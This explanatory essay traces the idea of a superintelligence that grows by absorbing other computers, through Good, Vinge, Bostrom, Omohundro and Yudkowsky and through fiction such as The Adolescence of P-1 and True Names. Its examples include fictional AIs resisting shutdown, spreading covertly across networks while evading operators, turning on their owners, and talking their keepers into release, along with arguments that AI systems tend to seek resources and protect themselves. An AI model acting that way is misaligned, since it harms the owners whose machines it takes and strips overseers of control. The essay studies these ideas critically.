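# The idea of a superintelligence that grows by absorbing databases and computer networks

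## What the idea says and the terms it uses

A superintelligence that grows by absorption is a hypothetical machine that continually acquires information and makes other computers part of itself. Each computer it absorbs makes it more capable, which helps it absorb the next. If nothing interrupts this process, one mind ends up running on most or all of the world's computers. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) describe a similar idea, "a single, titanic mind" that draws all cognition into one point, and reject it because they think its most fundamental assumption is almost certainly wrong.

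Four claims make up the picture:

1. The system keeps acquiring information.
2. It takes in other computers, so that their hardware works for it.
3. What it takes in becomes part of one mind.
4. Each gain makes the next one easier.

Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. A search engine constantly acquires information without absorbing anyone's computer. A criminal who hijacks a network of home computers puts other people's hardware to work, but there is no mind for that hardware to join. Gains can make further gains easier without any computers, as when a shop spends its profits on opening more shops. And a machine might do everything in the first three claims but still find each new computer harder to get than the last, because it took the poorly guarded ones first.

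### Singularity, superintelligence and substrate

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change so fast that earlier ways of predicting the future fail. The term is traced to the mathematician John von Neumann through an obituary by his friend Stanislaw Ulam, *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam put no quotation marks around the remark, so the wording may be his own. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) says von Neumann used the term for an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly design better machines, but Ulam's account does not support that reading because it doesn't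 mention thinking machines.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tied the word "singularity" to superhuman minds. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) observed that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, and made superhuman intelligence the essence of the event. Vinge described four ways it might arise: computers might "awake"; a large network might wake up together with its users; people and computers might become so closely linked that the users counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the brain itself. The second is closest to absorption, but the network becomes a mind as a whole rather than one machine taking in another.

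In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) compared accounts of the singularity and found that all the careful ones included acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Absorption is not one of these elements, and it could happen without a singularity if a machine took in computers over decades at a pace people could follow. A singularity could also happen while every computer was still doing its owner's work. Eden also distinguished two scenarios that are both called the singularity, one in which artificial minds surpass people and one in which people surpass their former selves by merging with technology, and blamed this ambiguity for endless confusion.

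The term "singularity" has been used more loosely since then. Kahn's *Welcome to the singularity* (2026) collected a year's announcements that the singularity had arrived or was close. The founders of the payments company Stripe dated it to 1 January 2026 because they had seen a surge in new businesses, though their letter conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, also said it had begun in *Import AI 477* (2026), the text of a lecture at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund. He meant that AI was speeding up science beyond what people can easily keep up with, and pointed to results in mathematics, biology and robotics. None of these claims requires one computer to have absorbed another.

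Superintelligence is a narrower term. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect that greatly outdoes the most gifted people at nearly everything, including original scientific work, good judgement and dealing with others. He deliberately left the hardware open, so it could be a single computer, "an ensemble of networked computers" or cultured brain tissue.

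The technical word for that hardware is substrate, the physical material on which a mind or program runs. A mind that could run on only one kind of substrate would have no use for a computer of another kind. Vinge reported that participants at a 1992 workshop of the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates. They disagreed about how far the computers of the day fell short of a brain, with estimates from three to ten orders of magnitude. Even if a mind can run on silicon, it does not follow that it can run on a great many separate pieces of silicon at once, as absorption would require.

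Writers also disagree about what counts as one mind. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. Evans and colleagues, by contrast, regard human intelligence as already collective. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their economic function, and argue that the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than the scribe. Neither the accounting system nor a million computers that merely cooperate well would qualify under Bostrom's definition. Vinge suggested that rules for telling self from others might one day depend on the bandwidth of the connection between them. On this view, the two halves of a brain make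 one person largely because they exchange far more information, far faster, than two people in conversation.

### Four relations to another computer

Suppose a program runs on its own computer, and a library across town keeps its catalogue in a database on a server in the basement.

The program can query the database. It requests a list of every book on tides from before 1900, and the library's software searches the records and returns the list. The program has gained a little information, and the server is unchanged.

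The program can rent or otherwise use the server. The library sells time on the machine at night, when it has no readers, and the program sends over a batch of calculations on tide heights, to be checked against dates in the catalogue. The server returns the results. The program's own computer still makes all the decisions about what to calculate and how to interpret the results.

The superintelligence can run a copy of itself on the server that holds the database. This makes two programs, which have the same code and start with the same memories. They can split a search of the database and compare findings, but each thinks separately, and their memories begin to diverge immediately.

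Absorption means making another computer or data store a working part of one system's own thinking. If a program absorbs a server and its database, its memory and reasoning extend over both machines. A single line of thought can then use the database as directly as data on the program's original machine, and neither machine holds the whole program.

Absorption differs from querying, renting and copying in what happens when the connection is cut. A program that only queried the database loses a source of information. One that rented the server has to find computing time elsewhere. One that installed a copy of itself loses contact with the copy, but both programs are still complete. A program that absorbed the other system is left damaged, with some of its knowledge missing and some of its thoughts unfinished. A capable system might prefer to rent to avoid this weakness.

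A program that downloads the catalogue gains the records without absorbing the library's computer. If the program is a language model and trains on the download, the contents do become part of it (Evans and colleagues call each parameter of such a model "a compressed residue of communicative exchange"), but the library's server continues to serve readers. Absorption also doesn't depend on permission, since a program could steal computing time without absorbing anything, or absorb the server with the librarian's consent.

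Much of what writers have imagined as machine growth is a looser relation than absorption. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good gave his machine a large electronic computer "at its beck and call" and a multimillion-dollar installation for retrieving information, which amounts to using one machine and querying another. Bostrom described a project to have a hundred thousand volunteers install a screen saver so that a central computer could give their machines tasks, which is also use. But he went on to suggest that huge brain simulations might one day run across the Internet, with each computer carrying part of one brain, which is much closer to absorption. The AI agents that Evans and colleagues discuss start new copies of themselves, assign them subtasks and recombine the results, which is copying with some pooling at the end. Vinge came closest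 to the full idea, with minds whose pieces can be copied and merged, and a self-awareness that grows or shrinks to suit the problem.

### The two loops in "recursive"

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's gains in ability help produce its next gains. Two quite different kinds of feedback loop fit that description.

One loop is improvement by better design, which is the chief subject of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself. There would then "unquestionably" be an explosion that left human intelligence far behind. A contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) restates the argument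 with a "seed AI", an easily modifiable program that makes a smarter version of itself, which then does the same. Each cycle is faster than the one before, and the program reaches radical superintelligence within weeks or hours. The whole sequence could take place on one isolated computer whose hardware never changes.

The other loop is growth through more hardware and data. A system obtains computers and information, becomes more capable by using them, and so obtains more. Its design need not change. Good mentioned this loop only in passing. In reply to a science fiction story about a machine that refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job, Good remarked that such a machine could improve itself out of all recognition "by acquiring new equipment". Good also thought it fairly probable that, if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, they could build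 an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. This was a guess about how much extra hardware would help, and Good gave no calculation for it.

Whether either loop runs away depends on returns, meaning how much extra ability a given increase in data, hardware or research effort yields. Suppose the first gain is 10 units of ability and each gain leads to another that is *r* times as large. If *r* is below 1, the total gain approaches a limit of 10/(1 − *r*), which is 20 units when *r* is 0.5. If *r* is exactly 1, each round adds another 10 units without end, and if *r* is above 1, each gain is larger than the last. Shorter rounds, which the seed AI is supposed to have, bring a runaway sooner if *r* is 1 or more, but otherwise only bring the system close to its limit sooner.

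For the hardware loop, *r* is the product of two numbers: how much ability each extra computer adds, and how many more computers the system can obtain with each extra unit of ability. If a computer adds half a unit of ability and a unit of ability lets the system obtain 1.5 computers, *r* is 0.75 and the growth gradually stops. A high value for one number can't sustain the growth if the other is close to zero. For example, a system might be very good at obtaining computers but gain almost no ability from them.

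Extra ability comes in more than one kind. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, a difference Vinge had earlier illustrated with a dog's mind running at enormous speed. After a thousand years of dog life, it might still not have reached a single human insight. Hardware that only makes a program faster may leave it similarly limited, unless the program uses the extra time to find a better design.

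The hardware loop is also limited by the supply of computers. It could start quickly if there were a large overhang, meaning a stock of existing hardware or data that a new system could use at once. After that, the system would have to wait for new computers or build them. Bostrom pointed out that computing power also can't grow exponentially forever, because even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only with the cube of time.

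The absorption picture adds the hardware loop to Good's design loop. More computers let the AI test more designs, and better designs let it get more out of its computers. Evidence for one loop is not evidence for the other. If an AI found a better way to train AI, that would support Good's argument, but it would not show whether the AI would think any better with a library's server attached.

There are three main views of where this leads. In the first, a single system grows by absorbing the others. In the second, people and computer networks merge into a global brain, a single thinking system. Its proponents often compare it to a superorganism, an organism made of organisms, such as an ant colony. In the third, held by Evans and colleagues, no system absorbs the rest and many minds continue to interact. The views differ on whether more data and hardware keep adding ability, whether scattered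 computers can work as one mind, and whether a system would take over other machines and manage to keep them. The last question depends largely on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as computing power and information.

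## How the idea took shape in stories and papers, 1946 to 1993

The idea of a machine that grows by absorbing other computers developed gradually, mostly in science fiction. In 1965, Good found it curious that people so seldom mentioned the intelligence explosion "outside of science fiction", and added that such stories were sometimes worth taking seriously. A story about such a machine shows what its writer had to assume to make the machine seem to work, though it can't establish that the machine is possible. Those assumptions changed a good deal between 1946 and 1993.

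### Joining machines together

In *A Logic Named Joe*, Leinster (1946) imagined a country where every home has a "logic", a machine with a screen and keys, connected to a "tank" that stores all recorded facts. A tiny manufacturing fault gives one logic, Joe, a will of its own. Joe explores the tank, blocks the censoring circuits and makes every other logic offer its owner a solution to any problem, including how to poison a wife or rob a bank. The answers come from combining facts that technicians had already stored, so the plot depends on an overhang of data. Nobody dares to shut down the tank, because business and communications depend on it, but Joe is a single machine. When its owner switches it off for the night, the offers vanish from every screen and the other logics go back to normal, because Joe had controlled them remotely without making them part of itself.

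Fredric Brown added the idea that joined computers could become a single mind. In his story *Answer* (1954), engineers connect the computers of 96 billion planets with one switch and ask the combined machine whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies, and a bolt of lightning fuses the switch shut. Brown assumed that joining enough machines would produce something different in kind from any of them, but he didn't explain why. People connect all the computers in one step, and the machine adds none itself and only stops people from disconnecting them.

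In Asimov's *The Last Question* (1956), the growth takes trillions of years. People ask a series of increasingly advanced computers how to reverse the running-down of the universe, and each replies that it has insufficient data and goes on collecting. The computers gain ability mostly through better design. The early ones cover a hundred square miles, while the visible part of a much later one is a globe two feet across. Each of these later machines designs its own successor, as in the design loop Good published nine years later. The old machine's data and individuality are then "submerged" in the new one. At the end, human minds fuse with the computer one by one, "in a manner that was somehow not a loss but a gain".

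Arthur C. Clarke used neither the engineers nor the succession of designs in *Dial F for Frankenstein* (1964), in which the world's telephone network simply "comes alive". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Computers* groups the story with other tales of machines becoming self-aware. Paul Otlet, H. G. Wells and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin had all imagined something like a thinking network before there were computers, but they had made people part of the mind.

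### Good's machine and its equipment

Readers could easily mistake two of Good's remarks for descriptions of absorption. One is his suggestion that a machine could improve itself "by acquiring new equipment." This would be absorption if the equipment were a computer and became a working part of the machine's thinking, but Good specified neither condition. He also didn't say where the equipment would come from or whether anyone else was using it.

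Good's machine would use the computer and the retrieval installation rather than absorb them. He assumed that the intelligent part would be an artificial neural network with a vast number of elements working in parallel, as in a brain. The ordinary computer beside it would handle operations that could be reduced to formal rules, and the retrieval installation would store a great deal but work comparatively slowly. Good included both because they would add little to the already enormous cost. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, he thought simulating all the neurons in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars.

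He also pictured the thinking part as compact. Many elements of the network might carry tiny radio transmitters and receivers, and two of them would connect by tuning to the same or nearby frequencies. Good wanted the range of these radios to be small compared with the size of the whole machine, so that each element would communicate only with its neighbours. With such short-range radios, a computer in another city could hardly have become part of the machine's mind, though it could still have served it.

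Good also gave some reason to doubt that gathering information makes a machine intelligent. He estimated that a person can't learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and computers could already store that many without much difficulty. The hard part was recalling the right statement when a problem called for it. If Good was right, a machine that absorbed one library after another would gain little until it could do this.

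### Force and infection

The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén published *The Tale of the Big Computer* in 1966 under the name Olof Johannesson. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction places it in a long tradition that treats machine intelligence as the logical end product of evolution on Earth. In that view, the growth of computers is part of natural history rather than one machine's plan.

D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, from the same year, added coercion to the idea. The computer in charge of American nuclear weapons discovers its Soviet counterpart, demands a link to it, and fires a missile when the two governments cut the connection. The computers then rule together, and Colossus orders its designer to build a more advanced machine on the Isle of Wight.

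In David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972), an artificial mind fights to avoid being turned off. The novel also contains one of the first fictional computer viruses, a program that infects other machines and could spread a mind's processing among them. John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) has "tapeworms" that travel through a national network and alter people's records. In *True Risks?*, an essay on early fiction about life online, the historian Janet Abbate stresses that the computer in Brunner's novel is strictly a tool for changing events elsewhere. The worms extend a human hacker's reach but don't make any machine more intelligent. Researchers at Xerox later borrowed the name for programs that ran across several office computers at once.

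### *The Adolescence of P-1*

Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) combined infection with growing intelligence. It opens in 1974 at the University of Waterloo in Canada, where a student, Gregory Burgess, discovers the university's IBM mainframe. He reads an article about teaching matchboxes to play noughts and crosses by removing their losing moves, and decides to try something similar on computer security. He breaks into the mainframe by hand and reserves a small area of its memory, which he labels P-1 so that the operators won't notice it.

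The program he writes there follows every telephone link it can find to another computer and tries to break in. It records each failure and adjusts its next attempt. When it succeeds, it sets aside a P-1 area on the new machine and installs itself there, along with everything it has learned so far. Each gain therefore makes the next one easier for Ryan's program, while Leinster's and Brown's machines have no such mechanism.

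The first version fails, and the university expels Burgess. He rents time on commercial computers, improves the program's ability to hide, and adds a command that reports how many machines it has infected and how much memory they hold. When the program begins to spread, he sends a second one to destroy it. The original stops responding, and he assumes it has been destroyed.

Three years later, P-1 contacts Burgess at work. By then it occupies almost every computer in the United States, some 20,000 mainframes with 5,800 megabytes of memory in all, and it speaks fluent English. P-1 explains that Burgess had given it two basic instructions, to look for more resources and to avoid detection. These were close enough to hunger and fear for a mind to begin forming, and it became self-aware once it had enough storage.

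Burgess wrote a program that copies itself, but the explanation leaves out how 20,000 copies become one mind. Ryan relies on their total memory to join them into a single thinker, but 5,800 megabytes over 20,000 machines is an average of only 0.29 megabytes each, and the machines communicate mainly by telephone. The total would have to matter even though no part of the program could quickly reach more than a small fraction of it.

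P-1 acts as if it has noticed the problem. It pays Burgess to develop Crysto, an experimental memory that is faster than the memory of the day and, in a four-gigabyte unit, large enough to hold the entire networked program. Although P-1 has taken over a country's computers, it wants above all to move into one good machine. It also tries and fails to take over Pi-Delta, a heavily protected government computer that could run for long periods without outside support. P-1 had broken into thousands of ordinary mainframes, but it needs human help to take the best-guarded one.

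The army attacks the building, soldiers kill Burgess, and P-1 sets off the explosives that destroy its main site. Months later, a terminal at Waterloo prints a message in Pig Latin. This ending makes more sense if P-1 is a program that survives as copies than if it is a single mind that has lost its main site.

In September 1981 the computer magazine *BYTE* criticised Ryan for expecting far too much of 1970s IBM mainframes, and suggested that he could have set the book in the 1990s and invented future IBM models. The criticism was fair about the hardware, since many phones now have more working memory than all of P-1's mainframes together. But a later setting would only have given P-1 bigger computers, and Ryan would still have needed to explain how the separate programs on them became a single mind.

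### *True Names*

*True Names* (Vinge, 1981) described absorption from the inside. The novella grew out of an incident in the late 1970s, which Vinge recounted to the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly in the interview *Singular Visionary*. A stranger on his university's computer started typing messages to him, and each tried to work out who the other was. Vinge ended the conversation by claiming to be a personality simulator that couldn't keep up the pretence any longer.

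In the story, expert hackers enter the world's computer network through electrodes on the scalp and perceive it as a landscape of swamps and castles. They hide their legal names to avoid blackmail. Federal agents have identified one of them, the novelist Roger Pollack, and force him to hunt the Mailman, an unknown figure who has been rewriting the programs that run the government. Investigators can compare the programs with paper records only in the older departments, where about 30 percent show tampering. The Mailman communicates by teleprinter and takes between an hour and a week to answer. Pollack teams up with Erythrina, a more skilled hacker, who suspects that the messages come from aliens in the asteroid belt because the distance would explain the delays.

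Their minds expand in stages. Pollack usually rents processors on communications satellites, over a connection much narrower than a video channel. Once the government has opened its systems to the pair, he notices he could simply take more. He checks that he isn't disturbing air traffic control or hospital life support, then steals the computing power of several hundred people, and Erythrina does much the same. They search five years of spacecraft transmissions in three minutes. Next they seize spare capacity all along the main network and become the biggest users in North America.

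The extra information nearly destroys them. Ten million telephone calls and the continent's entire video output pour into two human minds, and Pollack feels pain, then panic. "Use everything, not just the inputs!" Erythrina tells him. He sets the captured computers to work on the information, much as parts of the brain process sights and sounds before awareness, and spreads his consciousness across them. When the confusion clears, the story describes his former self as "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become".

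The passage distinguishes gaining data from gaining the hardware to process it, which the idea of growth by absorption tends to conflate. More data alone makes Pollack less capable. It helps him only when the hardware that processes it is part of his mind, and that is also when he goes from using other people's computers to absorbing them.

From here each gain makes the next one easier. The pair take over European and Asian data centres within minutes. The American military network resists, but by then they have more processing power than any civil organisation in the world, and their awareness widens as the network is, in Vinge's phrase, "absorbed into their pattern". Their expansion ends when they meet an opponent that has been expanding in the same way. DON.MAC, a program that the Mailman modelled on a murdered hacker, has more computing power than either of them and could beat either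 alone. It loses to the two together partly because it lacks imagination, so hardware matters a great deal in the story but doesn't decide the outcome by itself.

The battle also shows that absorption has a weakness, because a broken connection damages the mind itself. When DON.MAC cuts power and communications to the suburb where Erythrina lives, she suffers something like a massive stroke. She is frightened, her speech slurs, and her view of the world seems to have shrunk to almost nothing. Pollack finds thinking harder each time he loses a processor.

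Vinge was unusually careful to work out how this would harm everyone else. A computer that joins Pollack's mind stops doing its owner's work, so a machine that grew this way could not go unnoticed for long. In the story, nearly a billion people stare at blank screens, aircraft circle over major airports and run low on fuel, and a worldwide depression follows.

After defeating DON.MAC, Pollack and Erythrina control every connected computer on Earth and in nearby space, and they consider keeping that control. Erythrina has already run simulations and found that, because some military units are outside their reach, they would have to destroy at least four major cities, perhaps six, and later create a secret police of their own. They decide against it and withdraw, Erythrina taking slightly longer than Pollack. He feels his ability to think drain away as he closes off one faculty after another.

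Ten weeks later, Pollack has heard that something like the Mailman is still active in the network, and he travels to Providence with a gun in case it is Erythrina. She turns out to be Debby Charteris, an old woman whose attention wanders after a stroke. When she is connected to the network, one of her programs records her last thirty seconds of thought and reloads them whenever her attention lapses. She has also worked out who the Mailman was.

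About ten years earlier, a team at the National Security Agency had tried to automate the protection of computer systems. They wrote a small core program with limited abilities, which was supposed to live inside a large system and "gradually grow in power and awareness" whatever the operators did. The managers cancelled the project, partly because it reminded them of Frankenstein and partly because the program was slow and used huge amounts of storage. Someone carelessly left a copy behind. Over the years it grew, as it was designed to and because the network around it was getting faster, and it began protecting the system from everyone, including the owners.

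The Mailman fell silent for long periods because it needed hours of processing for a few seconds of self-awareness, not because it was far away or playing a trick. It left anything urgent to ordinary programs such as DON.MAC. In several years of running, it had been conscious for only fifteen or twenty hours. If "several" means three, that is two or three seconds of awareness per hour. Pollack and Erythrina got far more out of the network, presumably because they brought working human minds to it, while the Mailman had to build a mind from nothing.

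Charteris had stayed in the network to study what remained of the program, and found a way to make it accept any personality. A version of it is now running there, and she transfers a little more of herself into it each time she connects. When her body dies, she expects to live on in the machine, running as slowly as the Mailman did until she can design faster processors. She tells Pollack that he could probably still stop her, and he chooses not to. Both have given up their power, as the government believes, but Charteris has kept the means to regain it.

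At the end of Vinge's story, Pollack reflects that processors keep getting faster, and that everyone, himself included, will one day own the computing power that now takes a planet's resources. Charteris's copy might remain supreme for years or decades, but other minds would eventually match it.

In an afterword to the 1984 edition, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky asked whether such a being would be an extension of the original person or a new "person-thing" that merely resembled her. The Mailman worried him more. He thought the greatest risk would come when people designed programs to pursue goals and also to make themselves ever more powerful, because a slight design mistake could lead the programs to put their own goals first.

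Minsky's interest in that part of the story was unusual. According to Abbate, readers who went on to build things drew mainly on the novella's virtual world and its politics. The designers of Habitat, an early online community, named the novella as an inspiration, and campaigners for strong encryption recommended it to newcomers for its treatment of anonymity.

### What Vinge carried over into the essay

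Vinge made the argument in his own voice in a column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He called the creation of minds greater than ours a kind of singularity in human history, and suggested that this singularity already haunted science fiction writers. He developed the point in his 1993 essay, recalling that writers who tried to work out in detail what technology would do had once been able to put the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but now felt "an opaque wall across the future" that was getting closer.

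All four of the essay's routes to superhuman intelligence have some counterpart in fiction. Colossus and the Mailman are computers that become minds by themselves. Clarke's telephone system is a network that "wakes up". Pollack and Erythrina are people so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman. The nearest match for the biological route is Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1983), a story about engineered cells that become intelligent. Vinge cited it for its picture of the world changing within hours. He thought the three routes involving computers depended largely on better hardware, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

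Unlike the network in *True Names*, the one in the essay wakes up together with its users, without anyone having to break into anything. Vinge wrote that the Internet, as a combination of people and machines, was developing faster than the other projects on his list and might lead to the singularity first. His evidence was modest. He believed that computer systems had become so complicated that they would fail without the advice their administrators gave one another on USENET, a collection of online discussion groups. He was also somewhat uneasy about the prospect, and cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*, in which an Internet that wakes up along with all mankind is a nightmare.

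Vinge cited *True Names* only for the Mailman's slowness. Engineers might build a mind equal to a human's on weaker hardware if they accepted that it would run very slowly, but he called this far-fetched. He thought it much more likely that developing the software would involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. A machine with such hardware would need other people's computers less than the Mailman did.

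The idea of absorption partly remains in the essay's account of what would come afterwards, in which minds copy, merge, grow and shrink. Vinge also expected a greatly superhuman mind to be what Minsky called a society of mind, made of many simpler agents, some of which might be as capable as a person. But he described these agents as a kind of automation that fills a niche inside the larger mind, not as independent machines that it had captured.

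The essay also gives a motive for endless growth. Vinge argued that a mind of fixed capacity can't live forever, because after a few thousand years it would be more like a repeating tape than a person. To go on living, it has to keep growing, and it may then have little in common with what it used to be. He compared this, in speaking to Kelly, to a thimble of indigo dye, which colours a bathtub and leaves a trace of blue in a swimming pool but would be impossible to find in the Atlantic. The same doubt applies to a machine that keeps absorbing others, since the mind that ended up occupying all the computers might not be, in any useful sense, the one that started.

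The runaway in Vinge's essay, however, is Good's design loop. Vinge did not claim that a superintelligence would try to take over other computers, that each one it took would make the next easier to take, or that a single mind would be left at the end. He argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up because it would think fast enough to give its keepers advice that happened to set it free, but he said nothing about it taking over the computers outside. He also argued that competition made the singularity all but unavoidable, but he meant competition between people who wanted better machines, and they could get those without any machine absorbing another.

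## The view that one system will grow by taking in other machines

Vinge's essay didn't explain why a superhuman machine would want other people's computers. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro offered a reason in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), and other writers soon built on it. Their argument is roughly that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to acquire computing power and information, and that the world already holds a great deal of both, which a new system could use at once. They also argue that software, unlike a brain, can move onto new hardware, and that the first system to do so might gain a lead that no other could close.

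### From a harmless goal to more computers

Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including tendencies to improve themselves, to protect themselves and their goals, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called them drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The claim is therefore about systems whose designers do nothing to prevent these tendencies, and one well-behaved machine would not refute it.

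Omohundro's later paper *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) uses the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot develops subgoals of acquiring more computing power to run its algorithms and more money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Suppose it can look eight moves ahead on its own computer and nine with the help of several others. It wins more games when it looks further ahead, and winning is its only standard, so it would prefer a plan that includes getting those computers. Its choice would not depend on who owns them or what the owners were doing with them, unless the designers had made that part of its goal. Looking ten moves ahead would take many times more computing power again, so the robot would not soon run out of uses for new machines.

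Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into a general thesis called instrumental convergence. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these increase an agent's chance of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Bostrom listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology, and resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and pointed out that most people have good reason to fill in their tax returns but no drive to do so.

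Information also belongs on the list, but not all of it is useful to an agent. In the standard model, the value of information is the expected result of the agent's best decision with it, minus the expected result of its best decision without it. This value is never negative, but it is zero if the information could not change any decision. The chess robot would gain from a database of opening moves but not from a catalogue of books on tides. Bostrom added that an agent with access to reliable expert advice might have little need for knowledge or intelligence of its own. The argument therefore supports collecting useful information, and sometimes only querying it, but not the endless collecting that the absorption view describes.

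Having enough resources is harder, even for an agent with a very small goal. Bostrom imagined a machine that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra computers to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance of an undetected mistake, and each round of tests finds and corrects nine tenths of any remaining mistakes. The first round raises the chance of success by 0.0009, the second by 0.00009, the third by 0.000009, and every further round adds a little more. If computers are free and the machine has nothing better to do, it will keep acquiring them.

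Bostrom stated that the machine would keep taking computers only if doing so had no relevant downside and it had no better alternative. If each round carried a one in a million (0.000001) risk of ruining the paperclips, perhaps because the owner of a stolen computer tried to get it back, the machine would stop after the third round, since the fourth would gain it only 0.0000009.

Omohundro was more certain than Bostrom. In a short talk with the same title as the 2007 paper, Omohundro (2009) argued that "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" would converge on a particular architecture, including all the systems discussed at that conference. Bostrom wrote about what "many" agents are "likely" to do. He attributed unlimited acquisition only to a singleton, by which he meant here a superintelligence with no significant rivals or opposition. If an agent might have powerful rivals, he thought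 strategic considerations complicated the question in ways that "we do not currently fully comprehend". An agent that can't acquire resources easily may also find that further expansion isn't worth the effort.

Bostrom's argument that a system would pursue resources without limit applies most clearly to a system that already dominates. This is awkward for the absorption view, which uses the pursuit of resources to explain how one system comes to dominate. A few goals would also discourage a system from growing. On the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, the entry *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible and one whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. Such goals are odd, so these exceptions do little to weaken a claim about most goals.

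### The hardware and text already in the world

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described two overhangs, or stocks of existing resources, that could make growth sudden. A hardware overhang exists if, when someone first writes software of human-level ability, there is already enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. A content overhang is ready-made material, such as the text on the Internet, that becomes useful to a system once it can read about as well as a person.

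In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already suggested two subtler kinds of unused resource. He noted that a processor of the day ran through two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. He suspected that a medium-sized cluster of computers could think much faster than a person if anyone knew how to program it properly. On this account, a system could exploit unused capacity in machines that researchers already own, without taking anyone else's. He also suggested that people had not made efficient use of the experimental data they had already gathered, so a better reasoner could learn more from the same results.

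The content overhang has shrunk since Bostrom defined it. He imagined a system that first learns to read well and then reads what people have written. Large language models instead learn to read by training on a large share of public text from the beginning. By the time such a system could seek out texts on its own, it has usually seen much of what they contain. It could still learn from private records and new measurements, but these are harder to get.

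Yudkowsky never put much weight on stored knowledge. In a 2008 debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he argued that intelligence is "about being able to learn lots of things" rather than knowing them. He thought a well-designed mind would need less data than a person does, and that a few programmers acting as teachers, followed by a large pool of electronic data, would be enough. His example of the wrong approach was Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense facts in a form that computers can process. In *Hard Takeoff* he wrote that even Moon-sized hardware would not make Cyc frightening. In his version of the argument, taking in databases does very little, and most of the growth comes from hardware and better design.

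### What software could do with another computer

A person who inherits a second brain can't do anything with it. Software is more flexible, and Kaj Sotala's survey *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) sorts the possible benefits into four groups:

- **Hardware.** A digital mind could run faster, and could run more processes at the same time.
- **Self-improvement.** It could rewrite its algorithms, add new mental modules and change its own motivations.
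- **Cooperation.** It could copy itself, work with its copies without conflicts of interest, communicate with them more fully than people can in words, and transfer skills directly.
- **Freedom from human handicaps.** It need not share people's biases, or their habit of reasoning in order to impress or please others.

Sotala wrote that these factors *might* give a digital mind an advantage. How quickly it could benefit from them would depend largely on how fast hardware was improving and how easily minds could be modified.

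Much of this does not involve absorption. A human surgeon takes many years to train, whereas a hospital could copy a skilled digital surgeon onto a thousand machines overnight. The result would still be a thousand separate surgeons. Transferring skills directly from one mind to another is closer to absorption, but the two minds can remain entirely separate afterwards.

Ray Kurzweil went further in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), writing that machines can pool their resources, intelligence and memories, and that a million of them could join to become one and then separate again. He compared this to falling in love, which he thought people manage only fleetingly and unreliably. Kurzweil presented merging as a plain fact about machines. This is largely true of storage and processing, since engineers combine disks and processors every day, and two databases can share one index. It may not be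 true of minds, because their memories may contradict each other or depend on habits of thought that only one of the minds has.

Bostrom was more tentative. He wrote that advanced software agents "might" be able to swap memories, download skills and radically alter their own personalities. A population of them could then resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of distinct persons. He suggested that, for some purposes, it would make more sense to tell them apart by their goals than by their bodies or memories. If so, there may be no definite answer to whether a system that had spread over many computers was one mind or many minds with the same goal.

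Yudkowsky gave the best reason to expect a single large mind to beat a crowd of small ones. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees are not equivalent to one human. Similarly, a thousand scientists who have read every paper in a field between them and talk to one another are not equivalent to one scientist who has read them all and can connect their contents directly, because words carry too little information for the thousand to work as one. He concluded that adding people to a conversation should not bring gains like those from enlarging the parts of a single coherent mind.

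If Yudkowsky is right, a system that could absorb other computers into a single mind would gain more than one that filled them with copies of itself. But his comparison is between four chimpanzee brains and one human brain, whose parts lie a few centimetres apart. It does not show how four chimpanzees could become one human, or how thousands of computers in different cities could become one large mind. Yudkowsky complained that people who praise the wisdom of groups had never observed a hundred humans compete with a single mind fifty times the size, but he had not observed this either.

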